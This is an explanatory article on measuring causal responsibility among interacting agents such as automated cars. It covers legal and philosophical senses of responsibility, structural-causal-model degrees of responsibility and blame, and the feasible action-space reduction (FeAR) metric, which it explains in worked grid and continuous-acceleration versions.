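# Defining and measuring an autonomous agent's causal responsibility for what happens to others

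## What causal responsibility means when agents share a space

Causal responsibility is the extent to which an agent's action made a difference to an outcome or to another agent's situation, regardless of what the agent intended or knew, or whether it was at fault. The idea is old in law and moral philosophy. Engineers have more recently applied it to cars, mobile robots and pedestrians, because agents moving through the same space keep changing what the others can do. An agent may be a person or a machine. The actor is the agent whose action is being assessed, and the affected agent is the one whose situation changes. A numerical measure of the actor's share would help investigators after a collision, and would also help an automated vehicle choose between manoeuvres.

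### A car brakes for a child

*Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) introduces the problem with an example. A child walks onto the road, an automated car brakes abruptly to avoid the child, and the car behind hits the automated car. The question is who is responsible for the collision.

Causation alone does not single out any one party in the collision between the automated car and the car behind it. If the child had stayed on the pavement, the automated car would have driven on. If the automated car had not braked, the car behind would not have run into it there, though the child might well have been hurt. If the driver behind had left a longer gap, she could have stopped. The collision therefore depended on what all three did, and also on the actions of people who were nowhere near, such as the engineers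 who tuned the braking system. Lawyers routinely deal with cases like this, in which several causes are each necessary and none is sufficient alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American courts commonly find a party liable in such cases even though its act was only one cause among many.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses a threshold notion, on which an actor is causally responsible if it was a cause of the outcome, whether or not it was the only cause or the most important one. This avoids a long dispute about what makes one cause more important than another. Anyone who wants a number for each party's share has to address that dispute, because the number is a claim about the relative importance of causes. There is some precedent for this in courts, which sometimes consider the strength of each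 causal connection, as well as the degree of fault, when dividing liability among several parties.

### What blame, liability and duty add

Porter and colleagues adopt the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's division of responsibility into four senses: causal, moral, legal and role. The last three each include something that the causal sense does not.

The driver behind is morally responsible for the collision only if, besides being a cause of it, she could in practice have done otherwise and was in a position to foresee what would follow. A small child may well fail the foresight condition. To deserve blame, she must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people expect from one another. The driver meets all of these conditions if she was reading her phone, and perhaps hardly any of them if the car in front stopped faster than an attentive person could match. *Towards Formal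 Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern, 2018) formally defines blameworthiness and intention relative to an "epistemic state", which consists of a probability distribution over causal models of the world and a utility function on outcomes. Two drivers could then make the same movement with the same effect and differ in blame because they believed different things.

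Legal liability has its own conditions. A claimant in negligence has to show that the driver owed a duty of care, that she breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. Criminal liability generally also requires a mental element (intention, recklessness or knowledge), although some regulatory offences do not. To establish causation, courts look first for "cause in fact" and then for "proximate cause", which depends on factors such as remoteness and foreseeability. Legal theorists disagree about whether proximate cause concerns causation at all or only policy. Measures of causal responsibility correspond to cause in fact.

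Role-responsibility attaches to a position and exists before anything goes wrong. *What's my role?* (2024) gives the example of an automated driving system, which is responsible for carrying out the driving task while it is active. Likewise, the driver behind has a duty to keep her distance even when nobody brakes. On Porter and colleagues' account, the automated car can be a cause and have tasks, but it cannot bear duties, liability or blame, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act otherwise. Any blame for how hard it braked would fall on a person or a company.

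Most writers hold that causal responsibility is necessary but not sufficient for blame and liability. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) base their case for measuring it on this view in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*. They propose establishing the causal contribution from observable behaviour first, then investigating knowledge and motive. Vicarious liability is an exception to the claim that causal responsibility is necessary. If a delivery driver causes damage, the driver's employer may have to pay for it without having contributed to it, though someone, here the driver, must still have caused the harm.

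People more easily forget that causing harm is not sufficient for blame or liability. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that advises investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers associate it so strongly with blame. They also give an example of how narrow liability can be when a harm has many causes. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable. She had been negligent, but there were also well-documented engineering failures, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

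Some engineers use "responsible" to mean something closer to "at fault". *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules under which an agent is responsible for an accident if it did not make the "proper response" to the dangerous situation that came before. In the braking car example, responsibility would depend on whether the driver behind kept the prescribed gap and whether the car in front braked within the limit that the gap allows for, not on how much each contributed to the accident. If nothing hides the agents from one another, any collision between two of them involves at least one that broke the rules, but there may be no clearly responsible party when something blocks the view.

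### The counterfactual test

The usual way to find out whether an action caused an outcome is to imagine changing only that action and work out what would have followed. The best-known version of this idea is the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 theory, in which a cause is something that makes a difference from what would have happened without it. Courts apply much the same idea, known as the "but-for" test, when they ask whether the victim would have come to this harm but for what the defendant did.

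When we imagine that the automated car did not brake, we keep the past fixed up to the moment of that change, or just before it, so the child is still on the road. Otherwise, one could argue that the car would have kept going only if the road had been clear, and so without the braking there would have been no child in danger and no harm to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis excluded this kind of reasoning, which is called "backtracking".

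Traffic exposes another problem with the test. The effect attributed to braking depends on what the car would have done instead, which "had the car not braked" leaves open. The car might have held its speed and hit the child. It might have braked more gently, in which case the driver behind might have stopped in time, or it might have swerved into the next lane and hit somebody else.

Elsewhere, doing nothing is an obvious candidate for the alternative. A person who threw a stone could have kept her hands in her pockets. Moral philosophers and lawyers have both given this option special standing. The survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* sets out the view that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it, and one prominent analysis, by Warren Quinn, explains the difference in terms of action and inaction. Courts usually impose no liability for failing to prevent harm, except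 on people who had a special status, had undertaken to help or had created the danger.

As George and colleagues point out, agents in traffic cannot choose not to act, because they are physically in the scene and affect others whether they stay still or keep moving. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean. For a car on a motorway, it could mean keeping its speed and heading, or it could mean standing still. Standing still is about the most dangerous thing the car could do there, though it is harmless for a shopper in a supermarket aisle.

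So "had she not acted" needs a substitute, and they use, roughly, "had she done what was expected of her". They call the expected action the *move de rigueur*; a plainer name is the baseline action. This repairs the test, but it makes causal responsibility depend on an expectation, even though the concept was meant to leave fault aside. Suppose that the expected action, with a child on the road, is to brake hard. The automated car did exactly that, so there is no difference from the baseline, and its causal responsibility towards the driver behind is zero by construction. If the baseline is instead to carry on at constant speed, the same braking makes a large difference to her, although the physical events are identical.

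### The crash, and the options that were left

Most formal models of causal responsibility assign responsibility for an event, such as the collision discussed so far. George and colleagues instead assign responsibility for the state of the affected agent. Their measure, feasible action-space reduction (FeAR), is based on how many collision-free actions the actor leaves the affected agent.

Suppose the driver behind stops a few centimetres short. There is no crash, so there is no responsibility for a crash to divide. But for a second or two, the car in front left her with little choice except to brake as hard as she could. A measure of the choices available to her captures this restriction, and it can be calculated continuously while the agents move, including during near-misses.

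The measure also does not depend on what the affected agent does. In one set of simulations in the 2025 paper, George and colleagues place an agent between a second agent that comes up from behind and a third that cuts across in front. The responsibility of the second and third agents towards the first is the same whether the first collides with either of them or slips through. George and colleagues count this independence as an advantage, but an investigator who has to explain why a particular crash happened will need more than that figure.

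Another difficulty is that FeAR covers a single time window and ignores how the agents came to be where they are, a limitation noted in both papers. The driver's main contribution to the rear-end collision may have been the short gap she left before anybody braked. If the window opens when the child steps out, that gap is already a starting condition, so her tailgating isn't counted.

### Looking back and looking ahead

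Backward-looking responsibility concerns what an agent did. The actions are on record, at least in principle, and measuring the agent's responsibility can help to apportion damage or reinforce good behaviour in an automated system. George and colleagues also suggest a more modest use, in which an analyst applies the measure to a large collection of traffic recordings and flags the interactions with high values. Experts then examine those interactions for knowledge, motive and legal questions.

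In work on driving and robots, forward-looking responsibility is the causal responsibility that an agent can expect to have for an action it has yet to choose. (Porter and colleagues use the phrase for the duties that come with a role.) Before braking, the automated car could estimate how each available manoeuvre would affect the child, the driver behind and anyone in the next lane. The estimate is only as good as the car's prediction of how the others will move. In their demonstration, George and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the predicted actions of the other agents match their actual ones. On a real road these can differ, and so can the expected and actual responsibility. A car that swerves because it predicts that the van beside it will hold back may have picked the manoeuvre with the lowest expected responsibility, but still become a cause of the crash when the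 van speeds up.

### Four choices

Anyone who sets out to put a number on the automated car's share has to settle the following.

1. What to compare. It could be whether the collision happens, how probable it was, or how many safe options the driver behind had left. Formal causal models, which write the dependence of events on one another as equations, mostly deal with events; FeAR deals with options.

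2. Which baseline to compare it against. Hard braking, gentle braking and constant speed are all candidates for what the car would otherwise have done, and the choice can decide the result.

3. Whether direction counts. The braking made things worse for the driver behind and very much better for the child. One measure might set the improvement against the worsening, another might count only the worsening, and a third might record two large effects without marking which of them was welcome.

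4. How to share out joint causes. Changing one action at a time works for the braking car, because the collision needed every party's action. It breaks down when two agents hem in a third and either would have been enough. Take one away and the other still blocks the same moves, so that each in turn appears to have made no difference. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, therefore change the actions of a whole group at once.

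## Degrees of responsibility computed from causal models

A causal model makes the counterfactual test exact. It lists the facts that matter to an event and gives a rule for how each depends on the others, so anyone who accepts the model can work out what would have happened if one fact had been different. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined causation in terms of such models, and many attempts to compute an agent's degree of responsibility for an event build on their definition.

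### Two cars as a set of equations

Take again the car that brakes for a child and the car that runs into it from behind. A structural causal model of the collision has variables of two kinds. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Here they are C (a child steps onto the road) and D (the driver behind likes to follow closely). Endogenous variables get their values from equations:

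- B = C. The front car brakes hard exactly when a child steps out.
- G = D. The driver behind leaves a short gap exactly when she likes to follow closely.
- X = B and G. The cars collide if the front car brakes hard and the gap is short.

Each variable is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if it is false. A context is a setting of the exogenous variables. In the context where C and D are both 1, the equations make B, G and X all 1, and there is a collision. No variable in these models may influence itself through other variables, so the equations have exactly one solution in each context.

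To find out what would have happened without the braking, we replace the equation B = C with B = 0 and solve again. X is now 0. C is still 1, so the child is still on the road, and this is how the model rules out backtracking. Setting G to 0 instead also makes X 0, so the braking and the short gap both pass the but-for test.

The model also fixes, rather crudely, what the front car would have done instead. B has only two values, so the only alternative to braking hard is not braking hard. The model has no variable for whether the child survives that alternative.

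### From the but-for test to an actual cause

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when something else would have brought about the same outcome. Suppose a van pulls out in front of a cyclist, who has to stop. If the van had waited, a taxi would have pulled out and she would have had to stop anyway. The van therefore fails the test, even though it plainly caused her to stop.

Halpern and Pearl's definition handles the van example by holding some facts fixed. In the latest version, which Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner use in their 2018 paper on blameworthiness, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome in a given context if it meets three conditions.

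1. The facts and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. There is some way of changing those facts, while holding some other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had, that makes the outcome not occur.
3. No smaller part of the set would do.

To test the van, we hold the taxi fixed where it actually stayed. If the van had waited with the taxi there, the cyclist would have ridden on, so the van's pulling out is an actual cause. The third condition excludes irrelevant facts. Without it, pulling out with the radio on would also count as a cause.

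Now suppose the van and the taxi both pull out, when either alone would have been enough. Changing only the van's action doesn't free the cyclist, even with the taxi held at its actual value, because the taxi pulled out too. Changing both actions does, so the pair is the cause and each action is part of a cause.

An earlier version, from 2001, reaches a similar result in a different way. It allows the other variables to take values they did not actually have, so the van counts as a cause by itself if we suppose that the taxi stays put. To avoid counting too many things as causes, it also requires that, under the same supposition, the outcome still occurs when the van does what it actually did. This must hold even if we reset any of the steps between the van's action and the outcome to their actual values.

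### One divided by k plus one

Actual causation is all-or-nothing, so it doesn't distinguish a vote in a landslide from a vote in a close election. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a degree of responsibility that does. An act that causes an outcome has degree 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that act alone. An act that is not a cause has degree 0.

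Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five voters would have to switch to make the count 6 to 5, at which point each remaining vote for the winner would be decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the count had been 6 to 5, k would be 0 and each of the six winning voters would have degree 1. At 1,001 to 0, the degree falls to 1/501. When the van and the taxi both block the cyclist, each has degree 1/2.

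Later papers adapt the measure to the newer definition of cause. They add the number of facts in the smallest suitable cause to the number of variables held fixed, then divide 1 by the total. This again gives 1/6 for the 11–0 vote, because any six of the votes together form a cause. But the two versions sometimes differ. For the van that pulled out while the taxi waited, the original degree is 1, because the taxi actually did stay put, so nothing about it has to be changed. The newer version counts the taxi as a variable held fixed, which lowers the van's degree to 1/2.

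Neither version divides responsibility into shares that must add up to 1. In the 6–5 vote, six people each have degree 1. In the two-car model, the front car's braking and the short gap behind it each have degree 1. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. An insurer dividing a repair bill needs a rule whose results add up to the total, such as the Shapley value. The law does not always divide damages this way. If two people's rocks shatter a $100 bottle at the same moment, each thrower has degree 1/2, but under the American doctrine of joint and several liability the owner can recover the full $100 from whichever thrower can pay.

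The count also does not reflect how much each party did. Chockler and Halpern describe one person dumping 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumping 100 pounds, when the porch can hold 999. They report a degree of 1/2 for each person. By their own definition it should be 1 for each, because the porch would have held if either load had been missing. To reflect the intuition that the first person bears more responsibility, they propose giving weights to the variables. But the weights affect the degree only when something else must be changed before the outcome depends on the person's act. Nothing else must be changed here, so both degrees are still 1. The proposal would give degrees of 0.9 and 0.1 if either load alone had been enough to collapse the porch.

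The choice of variables matters at least as much. Suppose that Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. A model that records only who threw gives each of them a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the model also has variables for whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree becomes 1 and Billy's 0. If the modeller then excludes scenarios in which Billy's accurate throw somehow misses, Suzy's degree returns to 1/2. An investigator would face the same choice of model if two cars reached a third within a fraction of a second of each other.

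### Blame as an expectation

So far the model and the context have been known. An agent about to act often knows neither, so Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility. To calculate it, they multiply the act's degree of responsibility in each situation the agent considers possible by that situation's probability, then add up the results.

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. Each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. Similarly, suppose a driver thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a car is close behind her, and she brakes hard anyway. If her braking would be decisive whenever the car is there, she has degree of blame 1/5 for a rear-end collision.

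The degree of blame depends on whose probabilities are used and when. If a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous to people with high blood pressure, his degree of blame is 0 under his own probabilities, but much higher under those he would have had after reading the literature and checking the patient. Suppose instead that spraying a cornfield raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent, and that a cold costs the neighbour $300. Before anyone is ill, the expected cost of spraying is $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is one chance in three that the spraying caused it, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

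Such a calculation suits road accidents in which nobody can establish the decisive fact. But it is an average of degrees of responsibility, so it is as coarse as they are.

### Blameworthiness discounted by cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner drop the count of changes and look at probabilities directly. They take an act *a*, an alternative *a′* and a bad outcome, and calculate how much more likely the outcome is after *a* than after *a′*. If it is less likely, they set the difference to 0. They then discount the result if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

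blameworthiness of *a* relative to *a′* = (difference in probability) × (N − extra cost of *a′*) / N

The extra cost is 0 if *a′* costs no more than *a*. N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The degree of blameworthiness of *a* is the highest value obtained for any alternative.

The discount is for cases like Bob's, in which he could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's doing nothing raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, yet few people would blame him. As an invented driving example, suppose that braking hard carries a 0.5 probability of a rear-end collision, and that steering onto the verge would have reduced this to 0.1 but added 6 units of danger to the driver. With N = 10, the blameworthiness of braking is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. With N = 100, it is 0.4 × 0.94, or about 0.38. The definition doesn't determine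 which N is right, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the discount "somewhat subjective".

Their definition assigns blame for a particular outcome rather than for failing to choose a better act. In their example, an agent fails to pull a lever and six people die. If he had pulled it, five would still have died, and the sixth would have died with a probability of only 0.2. His blameworthiness is 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling the lever costs nothing, 0.8 for the sixth.

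Actual causation depends on what happened, while blameworthiness depends on what the agent believed before acting. An agent can therefore cause an outcome without being blameworthy for it, as in an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith. If he had not, a third man, Black, would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. The poisoning is an actual cause of the death, because Black in fact did nothing and we may hold that fixed. But if Black was certain to intervene and succeed, the death was equally probable either way, and Jones's blameworthiness for it is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable because, in their view, nobody is ever certain of such things.

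It looks less reasonable for groups. If every member of a fishing fleet justifiably expects the others to overfish, restraint by any one of them would hardly have changed the probability that the stocks collapse. Each member's degree of blameworthiness may then be much lower than an equal share, even though the fleet's is close to 1. They suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measure might help distribute the group's blameworthiness among its members, but leave this to further research.

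### Whether the agent could have stayed out of it

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees give an account that still treats the individual fishermen as causally responsible. It uses a different test of causation, developed by the legal scholar Richard Wright. On Wright's test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. In the 11–0 election, any six votes are sufficient and five are not, so every vote counts as a cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with the structural definition.

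Braham and van Hees add that the agent must have had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. They measure this by an act's avoidance potential, which is the probability that the act will not contribute to the outcome, given what the agent believes about the others. An agent meets the condition if a reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential.

Being able to prevent an outcome is different from being able to avoid contributing to it. Suppose the van driver and the taxi driver each felt sure that the other would pull out in front of the cyclist. Given that belief, neither could have changed the probability that she would have to stop, so on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure both have blameworthiness 0 for stopping her. But each could have waited and so stayed out of her way, which makes both responsible on Braham and van Hees's account.

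For traffic, this seems to me the more plausible verdict on the two drivers. The account is harder to apply more widely, because a road user cannot always avoid being involved. A car already alongside the cyclist may block her whether it stops or keeps going, and then no act with a higher avoidance potential is available to it.

### Plans that fail

Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, extend the structural definitions from single acts to joint work. They consider a team that has agreed who will do which task and in what order, and ask who is responsible when the plan fails. They turn the plan into a causal model in which a task gets done if earlier tasks have made it possible and the agent assigned to it intends to do it.

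An agent's degree of responsibility is the largest value of m/k over all causes of the failure, where m is the number of facts in the cause that were up to the agent, and k is the number of facts in the cause plus the number of variables held fixed. Suppose a road contractor has to prepare a site, a cable contractor then has to lay cables for traffic signals, and the road contractor finally has to surface the road. None of this happens. If the cable contractor was willing to lay the cables but never got the chance, the road contractor's two omissions are the whole cause, and the cable contractor's degree is 0. If the cable contractor would not have turned up anyway, the cause has three parts, and the degrees are 1/3 for the cable contractor and 2/3 for the road contractor.

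Nobody can observe whether the first contractor would have turned up, so Alechina and colleagues use the degree of blame instead. They suggest presuming that agents intend to do their tasks unless there is evidence against it, which makes the first contractor's blame 0.

They also worked out how hard these degrees are to compute. To show that an act is part of a cause, one must find a set of changes that would have averted the outcome and show that no smaller part of that set would have done so. In general this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and complexity theorists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. For team plans it is NP-complete. If there is only one way of making each task possible, a computer can find the degrees in polynomial time, which in practice usually means quickly.

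Plans are easier because completing another task never counts against success in these models. The same is not true of driving, where a driver who brakes may avoid hitting the car in front but cause a collision with the car behind. The favourable results for plans therefore do not carry over to a model of whether anyone on the road collides.

### Decisions that answer earlier decisions

Road users also react to one another. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) examines how this affects the definitions. The processes in the title, known as Dec-POMDPs, are a standard model of several agents who act step by step, each seeing only part of the situation, while chance affects what happens next.

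Such a model gives only the probability of each next state, but a counterfactual requires knowing what would have happened on this occasion with the same luck. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore rewrite the process as a structural causal model in which random "noise" variables represent the luck, and keep the noise unchanged when they change an action. Different models of the noise can fit the same probabilities and still imply different answers about what would have happened. The researchers choose a class of models that rules out one kind of counterintuitive answer, and acknowledge that this choice can significantly affect claims of causation.

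They then show that the Halpern-Pearl definition gives the wrong result when one agent responds to another. A bodyguard puts an antidote into either a victim's water or his wine. An assassin, who is watching, poisons whichever drink does not have the antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the bodyguard had chosen the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine, the victim would have lived, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as an actual cause of the death. But the assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had been in the wine, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

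Their own definition starts from a smallest set of actions whose change would have averted the outcome. An action in the set is part of the cause if the agent would still have had the same information when taking it, and only a background condition otherwise. The bodyguard's action is not in the set, because changing the assassin's action is enough by itself to avert the outcome.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also correct an odd incentive in the m/k degree. If an assassin poisons a drink once and would have done nothing further, the degree is 1. If he would have tried again after holding back the first time, two actions have to change and the degree falls to 1/2. A driver who cuts in would get the same reduction if she would otherwise have cut in a moment later. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave an agent's own background conditions out of the count, which restores the degree to 1. They also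 take a weighted average over all the causes instead of using only the one that gives the highest value.

To see how much this matters, they simulated a card game in which two teams of two players bid for prizes, and looked for the actions that kept one team from winning. They ran 50 games for each of five deck sizes and considered only causes and background conditions that together contained at most four actions. By their criterion, in most games where the team took 12 actions, the Halpern-Pearl definition wrongly counted at least two actions as parts of causes, and the but-for test wrongly counted at least three. Correcting such errors changed the players' degrees of responsibility. The largest change in any game, added across the two players, was between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the rule for computing the degrees.

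One five-round game, a 0–0 draw, had 19 combinations of cause, alternative action and background condition. Which player was more responsible depended on the rule for weighting these combinations. Player 0 had the higher degree of responsibility under rules that used little of this information, and player 1 did under rules that used more. For example, player 1 could have won the game for the team by opening with any of three other cards, while player 0 had only two such cards.

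The experiment shows that the definitions disagree often and by a lot. It cannot show which is right, because the researchers judged errors by their own intuitions about the poisoning stories and did not compare the degrees with anyone else's judgements.

They found the causes by exhaustive search. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising sequences of actions rather than trying them all, and then applies Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility to the causes it finds. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses formal verification. It adds operators for degrees of responsibility to a logic that describes what agents can achieve when chance plays a part, and also considers how agents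 should choose their strategies if they know that responsibility will be attributed. Checking a formula in the extended logic remains in the class PSPACE, so it is no harder in the worst case than checking one without the new operators, although problems in that class can still take exponential time.

### What a road would have to supply

An investigator could write down a model much like the one with two cars, and defend its equations, for a single crash with a few clear decisions. This would be harder for a continuous stream of traffic.

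The equations must be accurate even for events that never took place. An investigator can reconstruct how hard the front car braked, but must guess how the driver behind would have reacted to gentler braking. Triantafyllou and colleagues took the players' decision rules and the noise as known, but neither is available for a human driver.

The actions have to be discrete because the degrees depend on counting them, and the count depends on how finely the modeller divides time. Suppose that a van and a taxi box a cyclist in for five seconds, and that either would have been enough at every moment. If each vehicle's conduct is one variable, each has degree 1/2. If the modeller instead divides the taxi's conduct into ten half-second decisions, any one of which would have kept the cyclist in, eleven variables have to change for the cyclist to get out. By Alechina and colleagues' measure, the van's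 degree is then 1/11 and the taxi's 10/11, although both vehicles move exactly as before. Easing off the accelerator and stopping dead also count as one change each.

Dividing the agents' behaviour more finely also makes the search for causes longer. If three cars each have five possible manoeuvres at each of ten moments, there are about 10²¹ joint sequences of actions. Sampling avoids checking them all, but a search that stops early can miss a cause, and this can change the degrees of responsibility.

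Finally, all of these measures need a named outcome, and in a near-miss there is no collision to name. An analyst could name another event, such as the driver behind having to brake harder than some limit, but would have to choose the limit. A slight difference in braking near that limit would then determine whether there was any outcome to be responsible for.

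## Measuring how much one agent narrows another's options

Feasible action-space reduction (FeAR) measures how much one agent's action reduces another's options, so it doesn't require naming an outcome. An agent's feasible action space is the set of actions it could take without a collision, given what everyone else is doing. If the actor's action leaves the affected agent with a smaller set than the actor's baseline action would have, the actor has some causal responsibility for the affected agent's trajectory. FeAR is the proportion by which the set shrinks relative to that baseline.

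"Feasible" here means only that the agent doesn't collide with anything. Passing a cyclist with a hand's width to spare is feasible, and so is driving the wrong way down an empty street. George and colleagues (2025) point out that an analyst could use a stricter definition, which excludes near-collisions or breaches of traffic rules, without changing the rest of the measure, though their own examples all use the simple one.

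### Counting moves on a grid

The original version, which George and colleagues published in 2023, takes place on a grid of square cells. In each time step, an agent either stays put or moves one to four cells up, down, left or right, which makes 17 possible moves. The number of cells represents its speed. All agents move at once. If two of them collide, both stop in the last safe cell they occupied. A move that would take an agent off the map also counts as a collision.

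To find an actor's FeAR towards an affected agent:

1. Keep everyone else's actual moves fixed, try out all 17 moves of the affected agent, and count the ones that cause it no collision. This is the actual count.
2. Replace the actor's move with its baseline action, leave the other agents' moves as they were, and count again. This is the baseline count.
3. Subtract the actual count from the baseline count and divide by the baseline count.
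4. Set any result above 1 to 1 and any result below −1 to −1.

In short, before clipping:

FeAR = (baseline count − actual count) / baseline count

A positive value means the actor is assertive towards the other agent, and a negative value means it is courteous. A value of 1 means the actor has left the other agent no safe move, and George and colleagues then hold the actor completely responsible for that agent's state. An actor that takes its baseline action scores 0 towards everyone.

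The result can never exceed 1, because a count cannot fall below zero, so clipping only changes values below −1. For example, an actor that raises another agent's options from two to five would score −1.5, which is clipped to −1. The full formula also adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when the baseline count is zero. If the affected agent has no safe move under either the actor's actual action or the baseline action, the value is 0. George and colleagues connect this with Braham and van Hees's condition that an agent must have had a chance to avoid contributing. If nothing the actor could do would leave the other agent a safe move, the baseline action would not do so either, and the actor bears no responsibility.

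Dividing by the baseline count separates the actor's effect from the effect of the setting. An agent in a dead end has few safe moves whatever anyone else does, and the actor should not be held responsible for that.

The grid leaves out momentum. Its state includes only a map and the agents' positions, so a car that has just moved four cells to the right can move four cells to the left in the next step. Such physically impossible moves increase the baseline count, and if the actor doesn't affect them, they bring its FeAR closer to zero.

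### Two agents in a lane

The simplest example has two agents in a lane one cell wide. Agent 1 is on the left with two free cells behind it, and agent 2 is on the right with a clear lane ahead. One empty cell separates them. The baseline action for both is to stay in place.

If agent 1 stays, agent 2 has six feasible moves. It can step left into the gap, stay, or move one to four cells right. If agent 1 steps right, it takes the gap, so agent 2 can no longer step left and has five moves. Agent 1's FeAR is then (6 − 5)/6, or 0.17. If agent 1 instead steps left, agent 2 can move one or two cells left, which gives it seven moves. FeAR is then (6 − 7)/6, or −0.17.

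Agent 1 starts with fewer options. It has four feasible moves if agent 2 stays, five if agent 2 steps away and three if agent 2 steps closer, so agent 2's FeAR is −0.25 for stepping away and 0.25 for stepping closer. Each of these steps adds or removes exactly one move, but losing one move in four counts for more than losing one in six.

The agents collide in the gap between them if they step towards each other, but not if both step right. Agent 1's FeAR towards agent 2 is 0.17 in both cases, because the calculation does not use agent 2's own move.

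George and colleagues treat all of an agent's actions as equally likely, so their measure counts the loss of an unlikely move as much as the loss of a likely one. If the agents are cars heading right, for example, the move that agent 1 makes unavailable to agent 2 is a step in reverse. Agent 2's driver would hardly care about losing it, but it counts as much as any forward move. Weighting each move by its probability would require a model of how people drive, and George and colleagues regard independence from such models as one of the measure's main advantages.

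They also used the grid to find scenes in which agents affect one another strongly. They generated 10,000 random scenes, out of more than three million possible combinations, by placing four agents in a lane ten cells long and giving each a move (stay, or one to four cells to the right). For each scene they summed the squares of every agent's FeAR towards every other agent. In the scene with the lowest total, three agents stayed and the fourth drove into the end of the lane, so no agent effectively moved and every value was zero. In the scene with the highest total, the agents set off in a line without colliding. Each took options from agents ahead of it and gave options to those behind, which would have run into it had it stayed.

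This matters for using FeAR to choose traffic recordings for experts to examine. At least when the baseline is to stay, a queue that moves off smoothly at a green light can produce a high total and large positive values without endangering anyone.

### The options an agent keeps

For a group of agents, the values form a square table with a row for each actor and a column for each affected agent. George and colleagues fill the diagonal, where each agent's effect on itself would go, with the number of feasible moves the agent has divided by the number it would have if all the others took their baseline actions. They cap this ratio at 1 and call it "feasible action-space remaining", which keeps the abbreviation. In the lane, agent 2's diagonal value is 5/6, or 0.83, after agent 1 steps towards it. After agent 1 steps away, the ratio is 7/6, so the value is capped at 1.

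With two agents, the diagonal value is 1 minus the other agent's FeAR, unless that FeAR is negative. With three or more agents, subtraction doesn't work, because each actor's FeAR is calculated by changing that actor's move alone, while the diagonal value is calculated by changing all the other agents' moves together. If two agents block the same options, the diagonal value falls, but their individual FeAR values may not reflect the blocking.

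George and colleagues interpret the diagonal value as an agent's causal responsibility for its own trajectory. Under this interpretation, an agent that keeps all its options is fully responsible for where it goes, and one with no options left is not responsible for colliding. The value describes how much freedom the other agents have left it, but not what it did with that freedom.

### Accelerations instead of moves

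In the 2025 version, George and colleagues replaced the 17 moves with accelerations, since real cars and pedestrians don't jump between cells. An action is now an acceleration that the agent holds constant for a short time window. It can point in any direction and have any magnitude from zero to some maximum. Agents start the window with their current positions and velocities, so momentum now affects where they can go.

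The calculation for one affected agent goes as follows.

1. Project the paths of all the other agents. An agent's starting position, velocity and acceleration determine where it will be at each moment (position + velocity × time + ½ × acceleration × time²).
2. Cut the window into short intervals. For each interval, draw a square around an agent's position at the start and another around its position at the end. Then enclose both squares in a convex hull, which is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them. Two agents collide if their hulls overlap, and they stand still for the rest of the window.
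3. Divide the affected agent's possible accelerations into cells, each of which covers a narrow band of magnitudes and a narrow band of directions.
4. For each cell, project the paths that result from the accelerations at its four corners, and draw a single hull around all four for each interval. If this hull touches an obstacle or another agent's hull in any interval, mark the whole cell as infeasible.
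5. Multiply the width of each remaining cell in magnitude by its width in direction, and add up the results. The total is the volume of the feasible action space.

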